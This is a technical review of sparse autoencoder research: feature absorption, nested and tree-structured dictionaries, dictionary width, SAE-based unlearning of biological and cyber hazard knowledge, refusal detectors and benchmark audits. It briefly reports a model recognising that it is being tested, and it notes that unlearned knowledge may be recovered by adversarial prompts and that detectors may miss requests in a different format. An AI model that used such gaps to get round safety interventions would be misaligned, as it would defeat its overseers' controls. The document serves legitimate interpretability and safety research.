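For a dictionary, the closest equivalent of a directly measured general factor is a linear probe for the concept, such as the first-letter probes that Chanin and colleagues used to measure absorption. The result depends on which labelled examples are chosen, just as it depends on the choice of reference group in a factor model.

### Finding a hierarchy in the data

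A bifactor model has only two levels, while concepts often have more. For example, a spaniel is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Qiao and colleagues extended the method in *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis*, which handles only a general factor and one layer of specific factors, to find hierarchies of any depth. In their illustration, all 16 items load on a general factor. This factor has three child factors, for items 1–8, 9–12 and 13–16, and the first of these has two child factors of its own, for items 1–4 and 5–8. Item 1 therefore loads on three factors, one at each level.

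The method works from the top down, starting with the general factor and searching for groups among the items. It generates candidate groupings by continuous optimization and chooses between them with an information criterion. It then repeats the search within each group until no group divides further. Qiao and colleagues prove that this recovers the true hierarchy as the sample grows, if the data follow such a hierarchy and meet certain conditions.

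One condition is that no two items under a child factor have the same ratio of loadings on that factor and its parent. The nine-item example does not meet this condition, because the ratio is 1.5 for every item. Each factor must also have either no children or at least two, because a single child would load on the same items as its parent and an analyst could rotate the two freely. A factor needs at least three items, or seven if it has children.

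Like the retention rules, this method cannot set an SAE's width, because it finds fewer factors than there are variables. The child factors must also divide their parent's items without overlap, but Leask and colleagues' Einstein latent, with parts for both scientists and Germany, would belong under two parents. Still, the method's top-down order contrasts usefully with widening a dictionary. It keeps the general factor in the model while estimating the specific factors, so none of them has to replace it.

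### Broad and narrow measures

Someone who has limited testing time can measure one broad trait accurately or several narrow ones less accurately. Psychologists call this the bandwidth–fidelity dilemma, in terms that Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser borrowed from communication engineering. Bandwidth is the range of things a test covers, and fidelity is how accurately it measures them. The nine-item example shows why neither choice is always better. The table gives the correlation of two scores with three things that a psychologist might want to know:

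| Target | Total of all nine items | Total of the three verbal items |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Verbal ability, including its general part | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The specific verbal factor alone | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The broad score measures verbal ability almost as well as the verbal score does, because it averages over more items. Only the verbal score is much use for measuring the specific verbal factor, and even that score reflects general ability more than it reflects the specific factor.

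Researchers disagree about whether broad or narrow measures predict real outcomes better. In work on hiring, Ones and Viswesvaran argued in 1996 for broad personality traits because job performance is itself broad, while Schneider, Hough and Dunnette argued the same year for narrow traits that match a particular outcome. In intelligence research, Eid and colleagues describe a consensus around 2000 that specific abilities predict little beyond general ability. More recent studies have found that specific abilities do improve prediction, but the debate is still far from settled. Some of the disagreement comes from the statistical methods.

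The study's data suggest that whether a broad score is enough depends on the outcome being predicted. The three abilities had similar correlations with mathematics grades, between 0.35 and 0.40. For English grades, the correlation was 0.30 for verbal analogies and 0.14 for a task about folding shapes. A broad score would therefore lose little information about mathematics grades but could lose some about English grades. With 219 students, part of the difference between the two English correlations may be chance.

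This debate is about prediction across many people, where a broad measure can be useful even if it is wrong about some cases. Coverage is a stricter standard. In the four-feature model with full absorption, the parent latent has a correlation of 0.87 with the parent feature, about as high as the best values in the table, but it misses every token that contains the child feature.

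## Can a dictionary be trained to hold a general latent and its specific latents together?

An ordinary SAE can lower its loss by switching off a general latent wherever a specific latent can supply the same direction. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 change the training or the encoder to prevent this absorption, and the most effective one cuts measured absorption by 80% to 90%. Almost all the evidence concerns the first letters of words, which are very common concepts, and the protection is probably weaker for rare ones.

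### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the early ones to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The loss adds up one reconstruction error for each nested dictionary:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*₁‖² + ‖*x* − *x̂*₂‖² + … + ‖*x* − *x̂*ₙ‖²

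Here *x̂*₁ uses only the first *m*₁ latents, *x̂*₂ uses only the first *m*₂, and the last term uses the whole dictionary. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the nested sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A rule called BatchTopK sets the average L0 by keeping only the largest latent values in each batch of tokens. A small extra term in the loss revives dead latents.

The earlier example, where the parent is active on 25% of tokens and its child on 5%, shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary has one latent and the full dictionary has two. The table gives the average squared errors, without any sparsity penalty.

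| Arrangement | Inner dictionary | Full dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full absorption | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Separate latents | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Parent latent tilted 7° towards the child | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

Absorption doubles the total error compared with separate latents, because the inner dictionary has no child latent to supply the parent's direction. But separate latents are not quite optimal, because the inner dictionary is too narrow for both features, which causes hedging. The parent latent then contains about 12% as much of the child's direction as of the parent's, half the proportion in a dictionary with only one latent.

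A comment on *SAEBench*, the benchmark suite by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, also objects that the method assumes a narrow SAE reconstructs parent features perfectly, which seems not to be true. The innermost dictionary, with 2,048 latents, is within the range of widths where Chanin and colleagues measured the most hedging.

In a toy model with a known tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues found that a Matryoshka SAE's parent latent stayed active whichever child feature was present, while an ordinary SAE's did not. They had set the sparsity to match the true average number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. The result was similar in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a general latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general one no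 longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and a general latent that fired on both.

On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary SAE needed three. The general latent still misses some of the cases that specific latents cover, probably more than 5% of them, because the metric tends to undercount.

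The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed only slightly less well, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72% for the ordinary one, but training took about 50% longer. General latents also use up much of the L0, which leaves few active latents for specific concepts. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained a Matryoshka SAE on GPT-2 small with an L0 of 80. About 56 of the active latents came from the innermost 1,536, and only about 6 came from the outermost 10,752.

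Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka SAEs on a chess-playing model, where the true state of the board is known. The latents matched properties of the board no better than those of other designs, and somewhat worse when L0 was high. The researchers suggest that high L0 values were unsuitable for a model with only 512 dimensions. Still, nesting did not help in the test that comes closest to measuring coverage directly.

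### Rare concepts fall in the same group as their children

Nesting protects a parent latent from absorption only if the parent and its child first appear in different groups. If they first appear in the same group, every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other. The pair is then trained as it would be in an ordinary SAE, and absorption again lowers the loss.

First letters are so common that their latents almost certainly belong to the innermost group, while a latent for one word belongs much further out. But by Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, a rare concept that occurs once in 40,000 tokens would get its first latent between latents 30,720 and 65,536, in a group that holds more than half of the dictionary. Any of its children that have latents would be in the same group. A general latent for a rare hazard could therefore have the same gaps as before, and the published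 absorption rates would not show them. The exact frequencies are uncertain, but the problem affects any group that contains both a parent and its child.

Using ten groups instead of five reduced absorption slightly, but the reconstructions made the model's predictions clearly worse and the latents were harder to explain. Three groups gave better predictions but more absorption. Giving larger dictionaries more weight in the loss had much the same effect as using fewer groups. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the boundaries between groups at random for each batch, so that any two latents are sometimes separated. Random boundaries performed about as well as fixed ones or slightly worse on their benchmarks, which mostly use common concepts. For a rare concept, random boundaries may be the better choice.

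A Matryoshka SAE makes it less risky to train a wide dictionary. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, almost all of its scores improved or stayed level, while those of other designs often got worse. But the extra width may not add much. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, going from 16,384 to 524,288 latents raised the accuracy of probes on a single latent by about 0.6 percentage points, for both Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries. Someone using a Matryoshka SAE still has to choose a width, as well as the number, sizes and weights of its groups.

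### Penalising similar latents across a batch

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, leave the dictionary flat and add a penalty. The name is short for cross-sample consistency regularisation. For each latent *i*, the method finds the latent *j* with the most similar decoder direction and adds

ρ²(‖*z*ᵢ‖ + ‖*z*ⱼ‖)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative, and ‖*z*ᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent *i*'s squared values over all tokens in the batch. The training loss includes the average of these terms, multiplied by a strength λ.

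For a batch of 100 tokens from the same parent and child example, the two factors are as follows:

| Share of the parent's direction absorbed | L1 penalty | Sum of batch norms | ρ² | Penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| One third | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| All | 27.1 | 7.63 | 0.50 | 3.82 |

As before, the L1 penalty falls as absorption increases. The sum of batch norms is higher for full absorption than for separate latents, but it falls until a third of the direction has been absorbed and then rises. The similarity weight removes this initial fall because it is zero for perpendicular directions. In this example, most of the protection against absorption therefore comes from pushing the two directions apart.

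Jin and colleagues say their method has a theoretical guarantee against absorption, but the guarantee applies only above that turning point. In their trained dictionaries, the turning point was typically about 10%, and 88.1% of absorbed pairs were above it. The rest showed only slight absorption.

The comparison covered four designs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire.

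| Absorption rate | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | C²R | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 (mean of five runs) | 0.191 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The first row is the most reliable, because it averages several runs and the original absorption metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. In that row, C²R removes about two thirds of the absorption and the Matryoshka SAE about four fifths. Jin and colleagues write that C²R has the lowest absorption on both 8B models, but their figures show this only for Qwen, where the ordinary dictionary also has hardly any absorption. Splitting differs little between the methods. On layer 12, the average number of latents per letter was 1.04 for C²R, 1.07 for Matryoshka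 and 1.10 for BatchTopK.

C²R's advantage is that it hardly reduces reconstruction quality. On a scale where 1 means the model's output distribution is unchanged and 0 means the damage is as bad as deleting the activation, C²R scored 0.963, BatchTopK 0.962 and Matryoshka 0.960. C²R's gain over the Matryoshka SAE is small, given that it has nearly twice as much absorption.

C²R requires choosing λ instead of group sizes. Jin and colleagues used λ = 5, the largest value they tested that did not harm reconstruction. Doubling it reduced absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 and the reconstruction score from 0.963 to 0.952. They did not vary the dictionary width, so their results don't show whether absorption still increases in wider dictionaries.

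Rare concepts are a problem here too. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens will almost never occur twice in a batch of 2,048. If it occurs once, the batch norm is the latent's value on that token, so the sum of norms is an L1 penalty, which favours absorption. Only the similarity weight still discourages absorption. Jin and colleagues found no sign that rarer letters had more absorption, but they tested an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, so their result is little evidence of how well C²R protects rare concepts.

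### Tied weights and matching pursuit

Absorption in an ordinary SAE depends on the encoder and decoder using different directions. The child latent detects only the child feature but adds both the parent and child features to the reconstruction. Tying the weights forces each latent to use the same direction for detection and reconstruction. A latent that points along parent plus child would then also respond, at about 0.71, when only the parent is present.

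In the four-feature toy model, tying the weights eliminates absorption, so the parent latent fires on every child case. This also works with ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction is no longer exact. Tying the weights doesn't affect the choice of width. Success in toy models is also weak evidence about language models.

Matching pursuit shows how a similar idea can fail. This older algorithm picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) used it as the encoder of an SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, hoping it would first explain the general concept and then find the specific one in the remainder.

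One experiment used 20 artificial features, of which 11 were parents and nine were children. Three of the parents had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed the parent features into the child latents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the hierarchy but gave sibling latents negative components of one another. Hedging would produce this, because a parent latent that contains a little of every child forces each child latent to subtract its siblings. Only matching pursuit recovered both levels correctly, as long as the siblings' directions were not too similar.

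The result did not carry over to language models. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but much more absorption than ordinary SAEs, and probes limited to one or 16 latents did worse with it. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption. The slower matching pursuit versions took around 24 hours to train, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. On GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues also found more absorption and splitting with matching pursuit than with an ordinary TopK SAE.

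A small calculation suggests why. Suppose one latent points along the parent feature and another along parent plus child. On a token with both features, the combined latent matches best, with a value of 1.41 against 1 for the parent latent. Matching pursuit picks it first and leaves nothing to reconstruct, so the parent latent doesn't fire. Separate parent and child latents would need two steps for the same token. On a token with only the parent, the parent latent matches better, with a value of 1 against 0.71. The algorithm can therefore absorb the parent completely even though each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Chanin similarly suspects that the more flexible encoder makes absorption easier.

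Matching pursuit lets people change the number of active latents after training, but they still have to choose the width beforehand.

### An explicit tree

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each latent below the top layer has one parent and can fire only if that parent fires. The loss resembles that of a Matryoshka SAE, with one reconstruction for each layer of the tree. During training, the method periodically moves dead latents to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

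In tests on GPT-2 small with about 6,000, 24,000 and 49,000 latents, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similar rates of absorption and splitting overall, though Tree SAEs did better at the smallest width. At 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka or ordinary TopK SAEs. The main weakness of Tree SAEs was that they had many dead latents.

The rule guarantees that a parent latent fires whenever one of its assigned children fires, but not that it fires on every case of its concept. Each latent has only one parent, so a latent for "short" might be assigned to a latent for words about length. Nothing in the tree would then force the latent for words starting with S to fire on "short".

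The rule can also link unrelated latents. One parent latent in a Tree SAE responded mainly to times, such as "weekdays" and "morning". A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only when this parent did, but the parent's value on those words was low and seemed to mean nothing. Another parent had no clear meaning and fired on 20% of tokens, so many unrelated latents fired only when it did. A latent that fires this often can easily reach high coverage, so its coverage is very weak evidence that the latents are related.

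To filter out these pairs, Cao and colleagues train a probe for the child concept and require both decoder directions to resemble it, but some pairs in the finished tree still fail that check. Researchers also have to choose the number of layers and the size of each, such as a layer of 6,144 latents above one of 18,432.

### Does the model have a hierarchy to recover?

The false parents support the objection that a design that rewards hierarchies may produce them where the model has none. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work poorly for flat or categorical concepts. C²R is based on a different assumption, that latents for distinct concepts should have nearly perpendicular directions. Jin and colleagues warn that C²R may suppress real features whose directions are moderately similar.

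Matryoshka SAEs assume less than trees do, because they order the latents without assigning parents. But the order depends on how much error each latent removes, which may not match how general it is. A comment on the forum post *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example in which the parent occurs on 30% of tokens with strength 2 and the child on 15% with strength 10. Leaving out the parent adds 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the squared error, and leaving out the child adds 0.15 × 10² = 15. The inner dictionary would learn the child first and mix in the parent's direction, which is absorption again. The commenter adds that this may never happen in real language models.

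An ordinary SAE also imposes a structure, because its sparsity penalty replaces nested latents with mutually exclusive ones, as Dorrell showed. Chanin and colleagues showed with their "short" ablation that this structure is wrong for first letters. Park and colleagues (2024), cited by Costa and colleagues, found that parent and child concepts in language models tend to occupy perpendicular subspaces, which the nested designs require.

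The two mistakes also cause different problems. A needless hierarchy can leave a latent with some of another concept's direction, so ablating the latent also partly disrupts that concept. Needless exclusivity leaves gaps in the general latent's coverage. Those gaps are the worse problem for an intervention that has to catch every case, so a Matryoshka SAE is the better starting point for a common general concept.

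It is less clear that a model has a general feature for deception. If it represents scams, flattery and false alibis separately, with no shared direction, none of these methods can produce a true general latent. A nested dictionary might still produce one that looks general by mixing the most common kinds of deception.

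## Does a wider dictionary make an intervention catch more of a concept?

A wider dictionary can help an intervention damage a concept more than it damages everything else, but the intervention may still miss much of the concept. Most of the evidence comes from machine unlearning, in which researchers try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In the most direct comparison of widths, the intervention's effect on the target knowledge grew steadily with width in one model but shrank in two others.

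### Forgetting an invented author

*Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, by Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, makes that comparison. It uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. A model can learn about these authors only from fine-tuning, so the researchers control what it knows about them. Hatua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and three sizes of GPT-2 on TOFU, then trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents on the models' layers.

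To make a model forget an author, they took each latent's average value on text about that author and subtracted its average on text about the authors to be retained. They selected the 50, 100, 200 or 500 latents with the largest difference and turned them down while the model ran. Then they measured how much the model's loss rose on each kind of text:

selectivity = rise in loss on the forgotten author / rise in loss on the retained authors

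At a selectivity of 1, the intervention harms both equally. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Selectivity fell slightly in the smallest model and rose a great deal in the two largest. In GPT-2 Large, most of the gain came in a single step, from 8K to 16K. The rise in GPT-2 Medium is uncertain, because the last figure has a margin of error of 0.86. The choice of layer also made a large difference, but no pattern held across models.

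Hatua and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from larger dictionaries. The number of latents per dimension doesn't explain the difference. In GPT-2 Small, selectivity was already falling between 5 and 11 latents per dimension, while in Llama it was still rising at 32. But they tested only four models, three of them from one family, so something other than model size could be responsible.

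### A better ratio with a weaker effect

Selectivity can rise because an intervention does less. The paper's appendix gives the rise in median perplexity (the exponential of the loss) for forgotten and retained authors separately:

| Model | 4K: forgotten, retained | 16K: forgotten, retained | 64K: forgotten, retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94.3, 42.1 | 30.6, 14.5 | 18.3, 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17.5, 7.0 | 9.8, 3.8 | 3.4, 1.4 |
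| GPT-2 Large | 20.6, 12.7 | 193.8, 54.1 | 108.7, 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.2, 3.0 | 34.3, 9.5 | 132.7, 23.8 |

In GPT-2 Large, going from 16K to 64K latents cut the effect on the forgotten author by 44% and the effect on retained authors by 60%, so the ratio between them improved. Someone who wants to spare other knowledge therefore has reason to prefer the wider dictionary, but someone who needs to suppress every trace of the author does not. In GPT-2 Medium, the effect on the forgotten author fell by about 80%, although average selectivity rose. Llama was the only model in which the effect on the forgotten author grew at every step, and the harm to retained authors also grew eightfold there.

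Even Llama's result doesn't show that the intervention caught the whole concept, because the average loss rises sharply even if the intervention ruins only half the answers about an author. Hatua and colleagues warn that loss changes don't rule out recovering the knowledge with adversarial prompts, and that nobody should present their method as certified deletion.

The way they turned latents down also makes missed fragments likely. The selected latent with the largest difference between forgotten and retained text keeps about 2% of its value, while the one with the smallest difference keeps all of it. A latent a quarter of the way from the smallest difference to the largest keeps 37%. If a concept has one strong latent and many weak fragments, the fragments stay mostly active even when selected. The number of selected latents also stays fixed as the dictionary grows, so 500 latents are 12%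 of a 4K dictionary but less than 1% of a 64K one. If the knowledge splits over more latents in the wider dictionary, selecting the same number affects less of it. This may explain why the effect shrank in the smaller models, though the paper doesn't test it.

The sparsity penalty also changed with width. For the GPT-2 models, its weight was inversely proportional to width. The penalty also applies to the mean latent value, so adding inactive latents dilutes it. If the mean is taken over all latents, the same total activity is penalized 256 times less at 64K than at 4K in GPT-2, and 16 times less in Llama. The wider dictionaries could therefore have a much higher L0, which usually raises recall. This could explain part of any trend within a model, but not the difference between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, which had the same penalties.

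The SAEs were trained only on text about the retained authors, so they could not learn latents for the forgotten ones. A dictionary trained on text that includes the target might respond differently to extra width. Ten of the 80 Llama dictionaries also failed the paper's null test, compared with four of the 358 GPT-2 dictionaries.

### Shared latents explain only part of the trend

Hatua and colleagues suggest that a wider dictionary helps when forgotten and retained authors activate different latents. They measured overlap by dividing the number of latents active on both groups by the number active on either, once for the 2,048 latents that differed most between the groups and once for all live latents.

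Among the top 2,048, overlap fell from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large and rose from 0.89 to nearly 1 in GPT-2 Small, which fits the explanation. Other results fit it less well:

- GPT-2 Medium had the largest fall of all, from 0.97 to 0.46, but only a modest and uncertain gain in selectivity.
- In Llama, overlap rose from 0.91 to 0.95 between 4K and 16K, while selectivity rose from 3.08 to 4.35.
- Among all live latents in Llama, overlap fell from 0.94 to 0.34 by 16K and then stayed level, but selectivity kept rising to 6.06.

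The measure is also crude. A latent counts as active if its average activation is above zero, so one that fires strongly on the forgotten author and only once, weakly, on a retained author counts as shared. The comparison also covers only the top 2,048 latents, which are half of a 4K dictionary but 3% of a 64K one.

### Overriding fragments without finding them

Earlier unlearning studies kept the width fixed and improved the intervention. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge about biological weapons from two small Gemma models. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

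In one case study, researchers intervened on a latent for evolution and adaptation while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. The model switched confidently to a wrong answer only when they clamped the latent to about −18 or below, and even then for only 19 of the 24 orders.

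One explanation is that other latents, or the reconstruction error, carried enough information for the model to answer correctly. A strongly negative value can override those sources even if no one has identified them. In the four-feature model with full absorption, for example, the parent latent is inactive on tokens with both features, and the child latent supplies the parent's direction. Clamping the parent latent to −1 on those tokens cancels that contribution. On tokens with only the parent feature, the same clamp overshoots, leaving the parent's direction at −1.

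Farrell and colleagues clamped a latent only where it was already active, so their method could not catch instances of the concept that the latent missed. Clamping 10 to 20 latents removed a significant share of the benchmark knowledge, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, a method that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text. Farrell and colleagues proposed testing whether wider dictionaries with more specific latents would do better.

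Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) got much better results at the same width of about 16,000 in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*. They measure the share of tokens in a text on which at least one selected latent fires. If that share is above the 95th percentile for ordinary text, they clamp all the selected latents to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise they do not intervene. The table gives accuracy on questions that the original model always answered correctly.

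| Method | Biology questions (lower is better) | Unrelated questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Muhamed and colleagues' conditional clamping | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Guessing would give 25%, so little of the measured knowledge is left. A rule for whole texts tolerates gaps in coverage, because once the selected latents fire on enough tokens, the clamp also applies to the tokens they missed. But a single dangerous sentence in a long, harmless document might not reach the threshold. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also reports that conditional clamping preserves safe knowledge better than Farrell and colleagues' version.

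Suppressing a concept with these methods does not show that the selected latents contain all of it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that setting the latents to zero is a stricter test of whether they do.

### Detecting the concept and refusing to answer

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, train a sparse linear detector on how often and how strongly each latent fires during a response, instead of editing the concept. When the detector's score passes a threshold, the method replaces the model's answer with "I don't know."

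On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, accuracy fell to 0% from about 33% in a small DeepSeek model and from 32% in Gemma 3 1B. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points. Refusals count as wrong answers, so accuracy can fall below the level of guessing, and a score of 0% means the detector fired on every question the model would have got right. The knowledge is still in the model, but sampling 64 answers per question, rewriting the prompts or fine-tuning the model afterwards raised accuracy to 0.25% at most.

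With this design, completeness depends entirely on detection. Li and colleagues prove that if a refusal leaks nothing, the average leakage is at most the detector's miss rate times the worst possible leak. A 2% miss rate, for example, limits average leakage to 2% of the worst case. The detector doesn't need to include every fragment of the concept, as long as the fragments it does include fire often enough to reveal the topic.

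But the miss rate holds only for text like the test questions. Li and colleagues traced some of the false alarms to a latent that responds to confident openings such as "The correct answer is". Such openings were common in the examples of hazardous answers, so the detector had partly learned the style of those answers. It could be less reliable when someone asks for the same knowledge in a different format.

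### Latents that correlate with a concept but do little

A wider dictionary gives researchers more latents to choose from, so the selection method matters more. Most of the unlearning studies above choose latents by comparing how each latent fires on two sets of text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such comparisons can pick the wrong latents for an intervention.

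In their example, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The ranking depends on how latents vary across ordinary prompts, which may not show how the model responds when someone changes a latent directly.

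The gradient of the model's output predicts the effect of ablating a latent better than a linear probe does. It measures how much the output would change if the activation moved slightly in a given direction. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes. The comparison is a little unfair to probes, since a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a latent that fires only on earlier tokens. Still, latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts. The weaker effects in Hatua and colleagues' wider dictionaries could therefore come partly from poor selection of latents.

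Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries tend to have latents that are easier to describe, but this is weak evidence that they are better for interventions. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs, all with about 16,000 latents, and ranked them by how well a language model could describe their latents and by how well the latents steered a model. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.30, and the correlation was about zero once the researchers selected the latents that changed the model's predictions most.

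### Benchmarks that get worse with training

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, includes two tests in which researchers set latents to zero. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), they train a probe on deliberately biased examples, such as a set where all the doctors are men. They then zero the latents most associated with gender and check whether the probe gets better at recognising the profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works like the concept-removal test that Leask and colleagues used on GPT-2.

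In most SAE designs, SCR scores fell as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while scores for Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that splitting and absorption caused the decline. Ablating 20 latents changes a smaller share of a wider dictionary, but the decline remained when they varied the number of ablated latents.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives good reason to doubt SCR and TPP scores. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. With only ten ablated, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

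Chanin also tested 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and how closely the dictionary's directions matched the true ones.

| Latents ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.60 |

With ten ablated latents, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR, although SCR otherwise looks fairly good at that setting. TPP's higher correlations with dictionary quality are not reassuring, because they were just as high when the test used features too rare for the SAE to have learned. The scores are also noisy. Chanin's five TPP runs on one dictionary with 50 ablated latents averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 to show a reliable difference.

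The fall in SCR with width is therefore poor evidence that wide dictionaries are worse for interventions. Narrow dictionaries and partly trained ones may both have less specific latents, and could score higher on the test for that reason. The same caution applies to the lower scores that Leask and colleagues found for wider dictionaries. But the audit doesn't show that wide dictionaries are better, and all 35 SAEs on artificial data had the same width.

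Chanin did not audit SAEBench's absorption or unlearning tests, so the finding that absorption increases with width still stands. Similar checks would also be useful for Hatua and colleagues' selectivity measure. If selectivity were just as high in a barely trained dictionary, its rise with width would mean much less.

### Using a labelled direction instead

Some researchers think it is better to use a linear probe and skip the dictionary, and with it the choice of width.

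Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tested whether adding probes on SAE latents to a set of five standard methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then tested it on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes didn't help on average when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than ordinary probes when labels were noisy. They also often generalised worse to a different kind of text, such as another language.

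Width had relatively little effect on how well the SAE probes performed, but they did better with a higher L0 and more latents. This is some of the more trustworthy evidence on width, because a benchmark based on these 113 tasks was the most reliable in Chanin's audit. But the evidence is about detecting a concept, which a probe can do without using every fragment.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about a safety problem. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples, which is partly why the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. For interventions, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where simple activation steering worked better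 than more complex methods.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL) (2026)* reports a similar contrast for a model's confidence in its answers. Ablating any one of 300 latents changed the calibration error by about 0.01 percentage points on average, and steering with the best 128 made accuracy and calibration slightly worse. The paper's own steering method improved calibration by more than 15 points.

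To suppress a concept with a labelled direction, researchers can use linear concept erasure. In a simple version, they subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it, scale the difference to length one, and remove each activation's component along that direction:

*x*′ = *x* − (*u* · *x*)*u*

where *u* is the scaled difference. The two averages are then identical, so an ordinary linear probe can no longer separate the groups.

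Absorption leaves no gaps in erasure, because erasure doesn't depend on which latents fire. In the example where the parent occurs on 25% of tokens and its child on 5%, the erased direction is the parent's direction plus a fifth of the child's. Erasure removes about 96% of the parent's direction on tokens with the parent alone. On tokens with both features, it removes slightly too much, leaving −15% of the parent's direction. It also damages the child, which keeps only 77% of its own direction.

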